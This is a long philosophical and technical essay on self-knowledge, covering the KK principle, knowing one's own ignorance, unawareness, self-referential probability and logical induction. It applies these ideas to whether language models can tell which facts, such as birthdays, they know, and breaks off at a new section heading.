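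Das and Salow answer that a possible error makes a belief unsafe only if the error would have had the same basis as the belief. They take the basis of Magoo's belief to be reasoning from something he knows. With the 98-inch tree, he would have reasoned from something he believed but didn't know, which is a different basis. A belief reached by applying the rule to one's own knowledge can't be false, so it is safe.

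They argue that this treatment, which looks like a trick, is also needed for ordinary deduction. A woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that the field contains a sheep or a cow. The sheep had nearly escaped a moment earlier. If it had escaped, someone would have stopped her from looking and falsely told her that a sheep was there, and she would have made the same inference from a false belief. If both inferences had the same basis, she wouldn't know that the field contains a sheep or a cow, although she knows that it contains a sheep.

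An opponent can reply that the two inferences differ because one starts from sight and the other from hearsay. This gives the right result about the sheep and makes Magoo's belief unsafe again, because he uses his eyes in both cases. Das and Salow reject the proposal because it brings in irrelevant detail. They think the woman's conclusion is true because she deduced it from something she knew, however she came to know it. That view of explanation is reasonable, but it may not be enough to support the KK principle.

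They reply by limiting the margin rule in the tree argument to what Magoo knows by sight, as Dokic and Égré proposed. The drawback is that Magoo's reasoning about two trees can feel exactly the same to him even though he knows that he knows in one case and is wrong in the other.

They also restrict the principle to people who can apply the rule. A person must have the concept of knowledge, must keep the belief when they ask whether they know it, and must be able to use what they know in reasoning. Someone who can dial a friend's number without thinking, but can't otherwise recall the digits, isn't in a position to know that they know it.

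### Reliability under normal conditions

Greco and Robert Stalnaker defend KK with a different account of reliability. Stalnaker treats knowledge as something like the information a gauge carries about pressure when it is working normally. Suppose that under normal conditions Magoo's impression of a tree's height is never wrong by more than 50 cm. Conditions are normal, and a tree looks 510 cm tall to him. He knows that it is between 460 and 560 cm tall, because this is true in every normal case in which a tree looks that way to him. For the same reason, he knows it in each of those cases, so he also knows that he knows it. The same reasoning applies at every further level.

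This account gives up the margin rule altogether. If the tree is 460 cm tall, conditions are still just within the normal range. Magoo then knows that it isn't 459 cm tall, even though he can't tell 459 from 460 by looking.

Goodman and Salow (2017), in *Taking a chance on KK*, build their own normality account and find a further drawback. Someone flips up to 1,000 fair coins, one at a time, stopping at the first heads. It seems that a person can know in advance that the flipper won't reach the last coin, since that would take 999 tails in a row. To make their model concrete, suppose that ten tails in a row (1 chance in 1,024) is too likely to ignore and eleven (1 in 2,048) is not. If the flipper will in fact stop by coin 11, the person knows this in advance and knows that they know it.

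Suppose the first ten coins land tails while the person is out of the room, and coin 11 is about to land heads. The person still knows that coin 11 won't land tails, although there is a 50% chance that it will. If they had watched the ten tails, they would have lost this knowledge, because a few more tails would no longer be so abnormal by comparison. Goodman and Salow prove that defenders of KK can avoid this kind of result only by denying that people can know such things about the future, or by allowing people to gain or lose knowledge of the outcome after the flipping is over, without new evidence. They also point out that a normality account can include a margin for error, in which case KK fails. An appeal to normal conditions therefore doesn't establish KK by itself.

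### Using the margin only once

In *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, Cohen (2023) keeps the margin rule but denies that Magoo can apply it repeatedly. His argument begins with two teachers, Aya and Bob. Aya emails their students that there will be no quiz on Monday. Bob, who can't reach Aya, writes that if the students know from what Aya told them that there is no quiz on a given day, there won't be one on the next day either. He adds that there will be a quiz that week.

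A student called Dim rules out Monday, then Tuesday, and so on, and decides that the teachers have contradicted each other. Tim thinks the students can rule out only Monday, because they don't know that they know about Monday. Kim rules out only Monday and Tuesday, and the quiz takes place on Wednesday. Kim is right, because the students know about Tuesday partly from Bob, whose rule covers only what they know from Aya.

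Cohen's Magoo looks at an unmarked clock whose minute hand points to 17. He can see that it doesn't point to 0, and an expert tells him that his eyesight has a margin of one minute, so he can infer that it doesn't point to 1. But he doesn't know this by sight alone, so he can't apply the margin again to rule out 2, and he never reaches the false conclusion that the hand doesn't point to 17. Dokic and Égré stop the argument at a similar place, but Cohen thinks their two kinds of knowledge are unnecessary, since the same mistake is possible with the students, who get all their information from emails.

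Williamson's defenders can answer that all knowledge must be safe, so Magoo's new conclusion must have some margin too. Cohen grants this for the sake of argument but sees no reason for the margin to be one minute on the dial. He allows that someone might construct a contradiction from a series of different margins. Whether that would work depends on their sizes. If the first is one minute and each later one is half the one before, they add up to less than two minutes, however many Magoo uses. If they never fall below some fixed size, Magoo eventually rules out 17. Cohen's reply therefore leaves open what kind of margin applies to conclusions people reach by combining observation with reasoning.

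### Knowledge that iterates without end

Shrinking margins for error also appear in a position between KK and its denial. In *Iterated Knowledge*, Goldstein (2024) says that a person omega knows something if they know it, know that they know it, and so on without end. The KK principle implies that people omega know everything they know, while a fixed margin for error implies that they omega know almost nothing. Goldstein thinks that they omega know many things, but not everything they know.

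He argues from what people are permitted to do. Someone who has had two beers may drive home only if they are sober, and it seems they may drive only if they *know* they are sober, since otherwise it would be too risky. If every requirement also requires knowing that one meets it, they must also know that they know, and so on. People who omega knew almost nothing would then rarely be permitted to do anything. The same applies to assertions, which explains why the sentence about rain is odd. Nobody can omega know that it is raining while taking no stance on whether they know it. The oddity therefore supports omega knowledge but doesn't require KK.

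Goldstein develops three principles that are weaker than KK and leaves readers to choose between them:

- Anyone who knows that they know something omega knows it.
- If someone knows something, then for all they know, they omega know it.
- The margin for error can vary with the height of the tree, as long as it is never zero.

Applied to the tree, his position rejects KK and weakens the margin rule. It has the awkward consequence that someone can know something without being permitted to say it. Fiat (2025) argues in *Knowing to infinity* that the rule doesn't need weakening, because the margin for error is consistent with people omega knowing some things and merely knowing others. In *Fragile Knowledge*, Goldstein himself proposes a more modest principle that is compatible with the margin rule. It says that people who know that they don't know that they know something thereby fail to know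 it.

It is less clear that extra layers of knowledge are worth having. Salow, in *Iterated Knowledge Isn’t Better Knowledge*, describes someone who counts 350 people in a lecture room and could easily be wrong by five. The count is in fact exactly right, so they know that there are at most 355 people, but they don't know that they know it. A trustworthy oracle then tells them that they didn't miscount by between one and five. This leaves 350 as the only possibility within the margin, and they gain many layers of knowledge that there are at most 355 people. But the oracle would have said the same thing if there had been 370, so they have no better reason than before to think that there are at most 355. (Salow also gives a more complicated version, to avoid the worry that the oracle's answer casts doubt on the count.)

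### What each side would ask of a model

Suppose a language model reliably gives Einstein's birthday and adds that it knows the date. A reliabilist would accept that it knows the date, but would ask whether the process that produces the words "I know this" is also reliable. If the model says "I know this" after every answer, it would say so after each of DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and its claims would distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't no better than chance. Das and Salow's argument might still seem to imply that the model knows that it knows Einstein's birthday, because it has moved from something it knows to the claim that it knows it.

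Das and Salow accept that people can know that they know something without having a reliable way to find out whether they know it. A reliabilist who wants a model to decline questions at the right times needs a reliable way to find out whether it knows. The reliabilist would test the model on famous and obscure people, including kinds of questions it was never trained to decline, and check that it says "I know this" far more often when it is right. A probe that separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones wouldn't be enough, because the model has to use that information in its own judgment, though it wouldn't have to explain how it knows.

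An internalist would require an explanation based on reasons the model could find by reflection. The model might generate the explanation that many biographies give the date and all agree. But it could have learned to give this explanation from text by people who explain their knowledge this way, regardless of what its own answer is based on. One way to check would be to train a second copy on text in which the biographies disagree about Einstein's birthday. That copy should be less confident that it knows the date and should give the disagreement as the reason, without being told about the change.

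## What it takes to know that one does not know

The dispute over the KK principle is about whether people who know something can always tell that they do. DeepSeek-V3 didn't know Adam Kalai's birthday, so it would have had to detect a lack of knowledge instead. Negative introspection is the principle that such a lack can always be detected. Computer scientists often assume it for idealised agents, but philosophers almost universally reject it, according to the lecture notes *Epistemic Logic*.

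Negative introspection is also a stronger principle than KK. Suppose Ruth knows that it is raining. Then she can't know that she doesn't know it, because nobody can know something false. By negative introspection, she can tell that she lacks this second piece of knowledge. But if she didn't know that it was raining, negative introspection would have given her that knowledge, so she can work out that she does know. Negative introspection therefore implies KK, provided that people know what follows from what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) notes that KK doesn't imply negative introspection. If Williamson's argument about the distant tree refutes KK, it also refutes negative introspection, but there is a much simpler argument against the latter.

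### Confident mistakes

Ruth firmly believes that the town library opens on Sundays. Her belief is false, so she doesn't know it. But she thinks she does, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know. Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, points out that someone in her position couldn't know that they lack knowledge without having inconsistent beliefs. He has in mind a strong kind of belief, on which people who believe something also believe that they know it. If Ruth knew that she didn't know, she would believe both that she knew and that she didn't.

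Unlike Williamson's argument, this one isn't limited to close calls, since Ruth could be wrong by any amount.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a result by Voorbraak on what negative introspection rules out. Suppose someone believes that they know p but doesn't know it. By negative introspection, they know that they don't know p. Since people believe what they know, they also believe that they don't know p, which makes their beliefs inconsistent. So if negative introspection holds and people's beliefs are consistent, nobody wrongly believes that they know something. If people also believe that they know everything they believe, as in Stalnaker's strong sense of belief, then every belief is knowledge.

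One could restrict the principle to truths, so that whoever doesn't know a *true* claim knows that they don't know it. This excludes Ruth's case, because her belief is false, but the principle may still fail in others. A driver who looks at the only real barn in a valley full of fake ones correctly believes that it is a barn. Many philosophers would say that the driver doesn't know this, since any of the fakes would have produced the same belief. On that view, the driver also doesn't know that they don't know, because they have no idea that anything is wrong.

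Hintikka accepted KK but rejected negative introspection, because he thought that learning more can end ignorance but not knowledge. In his system, the situations that are possible for all a person knows include some in which they have learned more. They keep their present knowledge in all of these situations, so they know that they have it. But a tourist who doesn't know whether a museum is open has found out in some of these situations, so she doesn't know that she is ignorant. This is hard to believe, because she seems to know that she doesn't know. People often do know that they don't know something, but it is difficult to say when they can.

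### Fine's proof

The philosopher Kit Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, proves that there is one kind of ignorance that nobody can know they have, if KK is true. He says that a person is ignorant whether p if they know neither that p is true nor that it is false:

Ip = ¬Kp and ¬K¬p

A person has second-order ignorance if they are also ignorant whether they are ignorant:

IIp = ¬KIp and ¬K¬Ip

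Ruth believes that the library opens on Sundays, but it is closed. She doesn't know that it opens, because it doesn't, and she doesn't know that it stays closed, because she believes the opposite. She is therefore ignorant of whether it opens. She is also ignorant of whether she is ignorant, because she doesn't know that she is, and she can't know that she isn't when that is false.

The proof also assumes that whatever people know is true and that they know what follows from it.

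1. Anyone with second-order ignorance about p is ignorant whether p. Suppose they weren't, because they knew p. By KK they would know that they knew it, and so they would know that they weren't ignorant. That would settle the question of their own ignorance. The same holds if they knew that p was false.
2. They are therefore ignorant whether p and don't know that they are: Ip and ¬KIp.
3. Nobody can know this about themselves. To know it, they would have to know Ip, which is to say KIp. But what they know must be true, so ¬KIp would hold as well, which is a contradiction.
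4. So nobody can know that they have second-order ignorance, because they could deduce from it the very thing that step 3 shows they can't know.

Ruth can't discover that she is in this state and remain in it. If a friend tells her that the library is closed on Sundays, she is no longer ignorant. If the friend says only that her information is out of date, she still doesn't know whether the library opens on Sundays, but she now knows that she doesn't know.

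Ruth can't know that she has second-order ignorance or that she doesn't, so she is also ignorant of whether she has it. The same reasoning applies at every higher level, so on any question a person either knows the answer, knows that they don't know it, or is ignorant at every level. Fine compares this last condition to a black hole, but a single remark from Ruth's friend can get her out of it.

Fine extends the result from single claims to whole subjects, such as which candidates will win seats in the Senate. If KK holds, nobody can know even that they have second-order ignorance about at least one claim on a finite list. This is harder to accept, because the editor of an almanac may confidently believe each of its thousand entries, yet be sure that she is wrong about at least one, since every past edition needed corrections. A defender of KK has to say that the editor doesn't strictly know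 this, perhaps because it is only extremely likely.

### Without the KK principle

The proof needs KK, though only in step 1. The unconfident history student from the argument against KK shows why. If Williamson is right, the student knows the answer without knowing that they know it. They aren't ignorant of the answer, but they are ignorant of whether they are ignorant of it. They can also know that they have this second-order ignorance, and might report it by saying "I'm not sure whether I know."

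Fine proves that without KK, the principle that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, any pattern of ignorance across levels is consistent. Someone could have second-order ignorance, fourth-order ignorance and so on, with none at the odd-numbered levels. They could also know that they have second-order ignorance, know that they know this, and so on without end. Fine finds it somewhat paradoxical that failing to know what one knows can let one know other things about oneself.

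If KK is true, therefore, nobody who says "I don't know whether I know" can know that what they say is true, a drawback that defenders of KK rarely discuss. They can answer that the student doesn't really know the history, and that such remarks usually express a lack of confidence. Rejecting KK removes the logical obstacle to Ruth knowing about her second-order ignorance, but it doesn't help her much, because she is still sure about the library and has no reason to suspect anything.

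Carrara, Chiffi and colleagues (2021), in *We don't know we don't know*, reply that people can have a justification for *asserting* such ignorance even though nobody can know it. In the logic they use, an assertion has a justification if a proof of its content exists, whether or not any particular person has found it, so someone can justifiably assert "p is unsettled for this person, and this person doesn't know that it is". Their examples come from science, where researchers discuss questions such as what lies beyond the observable universe without knowing whether there is anything to find out.

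But the reply works only because it separates the asserter from the ignorant person. *We Don't Know We Don't Know* concedes that the situation would be puzzling if they were the same, and treats the asserter as an idealised subject. Ruth's friend can assert, and even know, that Ruth doesn't realise she is ignorant, since Fine's theorem is only about what people know of their own ignorance. Researchers who check a language model's answers against a reference book are in the friend's position, and the fact that they can find its mistakes doesn't show that the model could.

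### Questions that never came up

Ruth has at least considered whether the library opens on Sundays. People can also fail to know something because it has never occurred to them. Economists study this because people can't write contracts that provide for events they don't foresee. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who contracts for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway they want. This person doesn't know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say they know that they don't.

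Dekel and colleagues use "unawareness" to mean only a failure to think of a possibility. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. Similarly, a prompt that asks a language model for Kalai's birthday already mentions the birthday, so experiments that ask questions don't test for unawareness. A better test would be to have the model draft the building contract and check whether the draft mentions the driveway.

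Economists and logicians usually represent knowledge with a set of states, each a complete way the world could be. An event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it occurs in every state they consider possible. Dekel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes's Watson. The dog barks if a man breaks into the house, the cat howls if a strange dog gets in, and there is silence if nobody gets in. Watson understands a bark or a howl but learns nothing from silence, so on a quiet night he considers all three states possible.

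On the quiet night, Watson doesn't know that a man has broken in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he can't rule out the state where the dog barks and he does know. He therefore seems to be unaware of the possibility of a human intruder. But this happens only on the quiet night, so in this model "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody got in" are the same event. Watson knows that he doesn't know that nobody got in, so he isn't unaware of that event. The model therefore makes him aware of the possibility that he is unaware of a human intruder.

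Dekel and colleagues prove that this isn't peculiar to Watson. Let U(E) be the set of states in which a person is unaware of the event E, K(E) the set in which they know it, and Ω the set of all states. They impose three requirements:

- Someone unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
- Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of E in particular, although they may know that they are unaware of something.
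- Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose someone is unaware of E. By the last requirement, they are unaware of U(E). By the requirement about not knowing, they don't know that they don't know U(E). But nobody ever knows U(E), so "they don't know U(E)" is true in every state. There is therefore something true in every state that they don't know:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω)

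Standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state, a property called necessitation, so nobody in these models is ever unaware of anything.

Giving up necessitation isn't enough. Dekel and colleagues replace it with the weaker rule that someone who is aware of a claim knows obvious truths about it, such as the fact that it implies itself. Under this rule, a person who is unaware of even one claim is unaware of every claim and knows nothing.

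They trace the problem to using the same states to describe both how the world might be and how the person thinks it might be. A person who has never thought of driveway regulations should have a less detailed set of possibilities, in which it is neither true nor false that the regulations forbid the driveway. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a more general model in which several people can be unaware of different things.

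*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the theorem doesn't establish that standard models fail, and that they may be adequate for two of three notions of awareness. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation can't count against these models, because any real unawareness already violates it, and proposes a revised version. Any such proposal that keeps the three requirements also has to reject the weaker rule about obvious truths. Rejecting that rule is a real drawback, because someone who has thought about driveway regulations surely knows that if the regulations forbid the driveway, they forbid it.

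### What could replace a failed lookup

Negative introspection holds for some simple machines. The lecture notes describe an artificial agent with a database that can store a finite number of propositions. The agent receives only true propositions, and it knows whatever follows from those it has stored. It can scan the database to find out whether it knows a given proposition. If its table of birthdays has no entry for Kalai, for example, the agent can conclude that it doesn't know Kalai's birthday.

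The Stanford Encyclopedia compares negative introspection to a closed-world assumption, under which an agent has a complete overview of its own information. In database work, the phrase usually refers to the stronger assumption that anything missing from the database is false. This is sensible for a railway timetable, since a train that isn't listed doesn't run. But if a birthday is missing from a table, that shows only that the database lacks the date.

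Fine considers whether a person could do something similar by listing everything they know and treating whatever is missing as unknown. His theorem shows that this can't always work if KK holds, even with a complete list. A person with second-order ignorance would have to notice that the fact of their own ignorance was missing from the list, and they would then know of their second-order ignorance. The database avoids the problem because its search never misses an entry and its entries are never false. If someone enters a wrong date for Kalai, the search succeeds and the agent makes the same mistake as Ruth by counting the date as known.

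A language model's last step turns a list of scores into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities always add up to one. This happens whether the question is about Einstein, Kalai or a name that someone has just invented, so the model has no search that can return nothing. In place of a failed search, the model's processing would have to differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't, including kinds of questions that were not in its training data, and that difference would have to affect the answer.

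One possible sign that a model doesn't know an answer is a wide spread in its probabilities. The spread was probably wide when DeepSeek-V3 gave its three dates. But a model that had learned a wrong date from its training text might give that date every time, with probabilities much like those for Einstein. The spread can therefore show that a model has no settled answer, but not that a settled answer is wrong.

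Another candidate is a signal that a name is unfamiliar, such as the feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2. This signal indicates whether the model recognizes a person, but not whether it knows a particular fact about them, such as their birthday. It would therefore miss many gaps in the model's knowledge, as Brzezinka's results for famous athletes suggest.

If a model has learned in post-training to reply "I don't know", that reply can serve the same purpose as an empty search result. But the model has to predict when to use it, and the prediction can be wrong. Connecting the model to a database lets it get failed lookups, but these only show what the database lacks. The model may still know a date that the database doesn't contain.

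Any signal of this kind is therefore an estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and that its signal fires on 90% of the questions it can't answer and 5% of those it can. If it declines whenever the signal fires, it declines 360 questions it would have got wrong and 30 it would have got right. It answers the other 610 and gets wrong the 40 that the signal missed, an error rate of about 7%, compared with 40% if it answered everything. A more sensitive signal would catch some of those 40, but the model would probably also decline more questions it could have answered.

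## Limits from self-reference and finite memory

Better training could make a model's estimates of what it knows more accurate, but two arguments suggest that no amount of training would let it describe its own state completely. One is a proof based on a sentence about the model's own probabilities, and the other is an informal argument based on the number of bits in its memory.

### A sentence about its own probability

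Suppose a predictor assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. One of them is H:

H: My probability for H is below one half.

The diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic, guarantees that such sentences exist in any language that can express enough arithmetic and has a symbol P for the predictor's probabilities. If the predictor's probabilities are coherent and it assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove, then it assigns probability 1 to the claim that H is true exactly when P(H) is below 0.5.

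Suppose the predictor also represents its own probabilities exactly, so that whenever it gives a sentence probability x, it gives probability 1 to the statement that it does so.

- If P(H) is 0.3, it is certain that P(H) is below one half, so it is certain that H is true. But then P(H) is 1.
- If P(H) is 0.7, it is certain that P(H) is not below one half, so it is certain that H is false. But then P(H) is 0.
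- If P(H) is exactly 0.5, that isn't below one half either, so again P(H) is 0.

Every other value leads to the same kind of contradiction, so no coherent predictor of this sort can know all its probabilities exactly.

A predictor that is sometimes wrong about itself avoids the contradiction. Suppose a language model must answer yes or no to the question "Is your probability of replying yes to this question below one half?" If it replies yes 30% of the time, the right answer is yes, so it is right 30% of the time. If it replies yes 70% of the time, the right answer is no, so it is again right 30% of the time. Whatever its probability of replying yes, it can't be right more than half the time, although anyone who can read that probability can always answer correctly.

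### Knowing one's probabilities to within an interval

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for a predictor to be coherent and still know its probabilities almost exactly. They did this work at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) compares their result with a well-known limit on truth. An expressive language can't contain a predicate that picks out its own true sentences, but it can contain its own probability function. The rule they adopted is:

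If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

Here φ is any sentence, and a and b are any rational numbers. A predictor that gives H a probability of 0.5 is certain that this probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and also between 0.4999 and 0.5001. But no such interval settles whether the probability is below 0.5. The predictor can therefore give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that it is very slightly below 0.5. This amounts to giving H a probability of 0.5, so there is no contradiction.

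The intervals have to be open, meaning they exclude their endpoints. If the rule also covered intervals that include their endpoints, it would apply to the interval from 0.5 to 1. The predictor would then be certain that P(H) is at least 0.5, and the contradiction would return.

The proof that such a predictor is possible starts with any coherent set of probabilities and lists every true interval statement about it. It then matches that set with every coherent set that assigns probability 1 to those statements. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one set is matched with itself, and that set obeys the rule. The proof doesn't show how to compute it.

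A predictor can obey the rule, but *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that such a predictor must assign probability zero to the combined claim that its probabilities are coherent and obey a version of the rule stated in its own language.

*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) reaches a similar limit from a small set of probability axioms that allow self-reference. It adds a principle like KK, that anyone who is certain of something is certain that they are certain of it, and derives a contradiction from a sentence L: "I am not certain of L."

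1. Suppose the predictor is certain of L. By the added principle, it is certain that it is certain of L, and so it is certain that L is false. It can't be certain of both, so it isn't certain of L.
2. But that is what L states, so this reasoning has proved L. The predictor is certain of whatever the axioms prove, so it is certain of L after all.

The counterpart of negative introspection, that anyone who is not certain of something is certain that they are not certain of it, also leads to a contradiction. So does a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought uncontroversial, that a claim is 70% likely, supposing that one's probability for it is 70%. The principle fails for L because, supposing that one is certain of L, L is false.

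Cieśliński and colleagues note that their results agree with Williamson's position, which he supports on other grounds. They add that their proof rules out the KK-like principle only as an axiom, which the predictor would have to be certain of. It doesn't show that the principle is false of every predictor. Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) proposes another solution. It gives some self-referential sentences only a range of probabilities, and it uses a truth predicate to restate introspection principles so that they are consistent.

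### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a predictor, computable at least in principle, that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day as it proves more theorems. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A predictor is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

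The introspection theorem for logical inductors applies to a sequence of sentences, one for each day, that a program can generate efficiently. Suppose that each day the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that its probability for that day's sentence is above 0.7. The theorem allows a buffer on each side of 0.7, which can shrink toward zero as the days pass. If the buffer is 0.01 and the sentence's probability is 0.72, the inductor assigns the claim a high probability. If the sentence's probability is 0.68, it assigns the claim a low probability. The theorem guarantees nothing when the sentence's probability is between 0.69 and 0.71. Outside that range, the high probabilities approach 1 and the low ones approach 0 as the days pass.

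A second theorem covers sentences like H. For example, suppose a share pays $1 if its own price on a given day is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the share would be sure to pay, so traders would buy it and push the price up. If the price were clearly above, the share would be worthless and they would sell. The price therefore settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. To these traders, the price looks 80% likely to be below the threshold, which makes the share worth 80 cents. For any threshold p, the inductor's probability for the sentence approaches p.

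Both theorems describe long-run behavior. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if someone replaced all of its probabilities on day 23 with zero. So the theorems don't guarantee accurate self-knowledge on any particular day. Ordinary language models also don't satisfy the condition about traders.

These results resemble Williamson's margin for error, because self-knowledge is accurate away from a line and fails close to it. But Mr Magoo's eyesight fixes the size of his margin, while a logical inductor's buffer can become as small as one likes. In Weatherson's example of the digital scale, each extra layer of self-knowledge also widened the range by 10 g on either side, whereas under the open-interval rule the range stays the same. For example, a predictor whose probability for a sentence lies between 0.6 and 0.7 is certain that it lies in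 that range. By the same rule, it is also certain that its probability for this claim is above 99%, or above any other figure short of 100%.

The difficulty also has a different cause. Whether H is true depends on the predictor's probability for H, whereas the height of a tree doesn't depend on what Magoo thinks it is. A question about Einstein's birthday doesn't mention anyone's probabilities, so the paradox gives no reason to think a model couldn't know exactly what probability it assigns to each date.

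Even an exact account of a model's own probabilities wouldn't show whether its answer was right. Ruth could know exactly how confident she is that the library opens on Sundays and still be wrong about it. So although self-reference rules out a complete account of one's own probabilities, it has little bearing on whether a model can distinguish the birthdays it has learned from those it hasn't.

### The bits left over

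In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained language models to predict their own accuracy. In their discussion, they say it is unclear whether a finite system can fully represent the limits of its knowledge, and compare the problem to a map that must include a complete drawing of itself. A footnote gives an informal argument based on memory. If a system has n bits of memory and uses m of them for knowledge, only n − m are left to describe the limits of that knowledge. But the description has to cover both the knowledge and itself, which together take up all n bits. With 100 bits of memory and 80 bits of knowledge, for example, 20 bits would have to describe 100.

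The argument assumes that a description needs as much separate storage as the thing it describes. Programs that print their own complete text, known as quines, show that it doesn't. An English version is an instruction to a printer:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A printer that follows this instruction reproduces the whole instruction, including the quotation marks. It prints the quoted words once as they are and once inside quotation marks, so they don't need a further description.

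The same method works for a program that also stores knowledge. Suppose a program has a million-bit table of birthdays and 10,000 bits of code. To print itself, it needs a second copy of the code but not of the table, which it can read and print directly. It therefore needs about 1,020,000 bits in all (ignoring punctuation), of which 20,000 are outside the table.

Neural networks face a version of the footnote's problem. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) points out that a network can't output all its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at once, because each output needs at least one more weight, which would need another output. *Neural Network Quine* (2018) avoids this by training a network to take the position of a weight as input and predict its value, so that one output can be used for many weights.

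But a program can reproduce itself perfectly without representing the limits of its knowledge. If its table contains a wrong birthday for Adam Kalai, it prints the wrong date. It would need evidence from outside the table to detect the mistake. Quines show that the footnote's arithmetic is wrong, but not that a finite system can represent all the limits of its knowledge.

### What an irregular boundary costs

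A short rule can mark an unlimited number of gaps in a model's knowledge. For example, a model whose training text ends on a certain date could store that date and represent that it has no information about later events. The memory needed depends less on how many gaps there are than on how irregular they are.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, and the model already represents how famous each of them is. The number of bits needed to record whose birthdays it knows depends on the pattern:

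| Whose birthdays the model knows | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Everyone above some point in the ranking by fame | About 10 |
| The same, with 50 exceptions | About 290 |
| 500 people in no pattern | About 995 |

If the model knows the birthdays of 500 people scattered without pattern among a million, a complete record of which 500 people these are takes about 6,200 bits. That is more than the dates themselves take, which is about 4,260 bits.

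A less accurate record is cheaper, and Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, work out by how much. They consider a system that stores random facts, which have no pattern to infer them from, and must tell them apart from a much larger number of plausible statements that are not among them. They treat everything outside the stored set as false. The system gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. They prove that, when facts are very rare among plausible statements, the minimum memory per fact is

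KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits

where μ_K is the distribution of confidence over facts, μ_N is the distribution over non-facts, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different the two are. If the system accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the non-facts, this works out to log₂(1/ε). Wrongly accepting 1% costs about 6.6 bits per fact, and each halving of that rate costs one more bit per fact.

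Recording which 500 people's birthdays a system knows, out of a million people, takes 6,200 bits. Allowing a 1% error rate reduces this to about 3,300 bits, but the system would then count about 10,000 other people's birthdays as known.

Guo and Li prove that, under log-loss, the best strategy for a system short of memory is to give all facts the same high confidence and each non-fact either zero or that same confidence. Forgetting some facts or becoming less confident about all of them is less effective. Under the best strategy, no confidence threshold can separate the wrongly accepted non-facts from the facts, because their scores are the same. Guo and Li found this tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in pretrained language models fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real ISBNs.

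Large models have billions of weights, but Guo and Li argue that the memory available for random facts may be much smaller. Training discourages pure memorization, and it uses memory first for language and reasoning because they reduce the loss more. Further training on the facts can make more memory available for them, and letting the model consult documents largely removes the limit.

Real gaps in knowledge are also rarely as random as the theorem assumes, because training texts mention famous people's birthdays more often than obscure people's. In the example with 50 exceptions, a model could save about 280 bits by recording only the cutoff in the ranking, but for 50 of the 1,000 people it would be wrong about whether it knew their birthdays.

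## The case that learning to predict text teaches a model how much it knows

A model with limited memory can't store an exact record of which birthdays it knows, but it could still learn to estimate fairly well whether it knows a given one. The main reason to expect this is that log-loss penalizes a model whose confidence is higher or lower than its accuracy warrants. Training on text might therefore teach a model something about the limits of its knowledge without anyone intending it.

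### Asking a model about its own answers

Early evidence came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which studied base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models assigned to the letters closely matched how often those options were right.

They then had the models answer open questions, showed them their own answers, and asked whether each answer was true or false. They called the probability a model gave to "true" P(True). When the 52-billion-parameter model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its answers to a question before asking about one of them improved its judgments of short answers. But without worked examples in the prompt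 to show the format, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. And when "none of the above" replaced one of the lettered options in multiple-choice questions, even the largest model chose it too rarely.

In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its success before proposing an answer. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained it to predict from the question alone what share of its answers would be right. They called this forecast P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, the forecast was very well calibrated and had a discrimination score of 0.86. It also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the forecast was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although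 the training had included only bare questions.

P(IK) contained some information about the particular model, not only about how hard a question is for anyone, when Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size that had learned from different text. The differences were small. On the questions that only model A got right, model A's P(IK) averaged 46%, compared with 41% on those that only model B got right. Model B's averaged 48% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on model A's.

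### Confidence in a meaning

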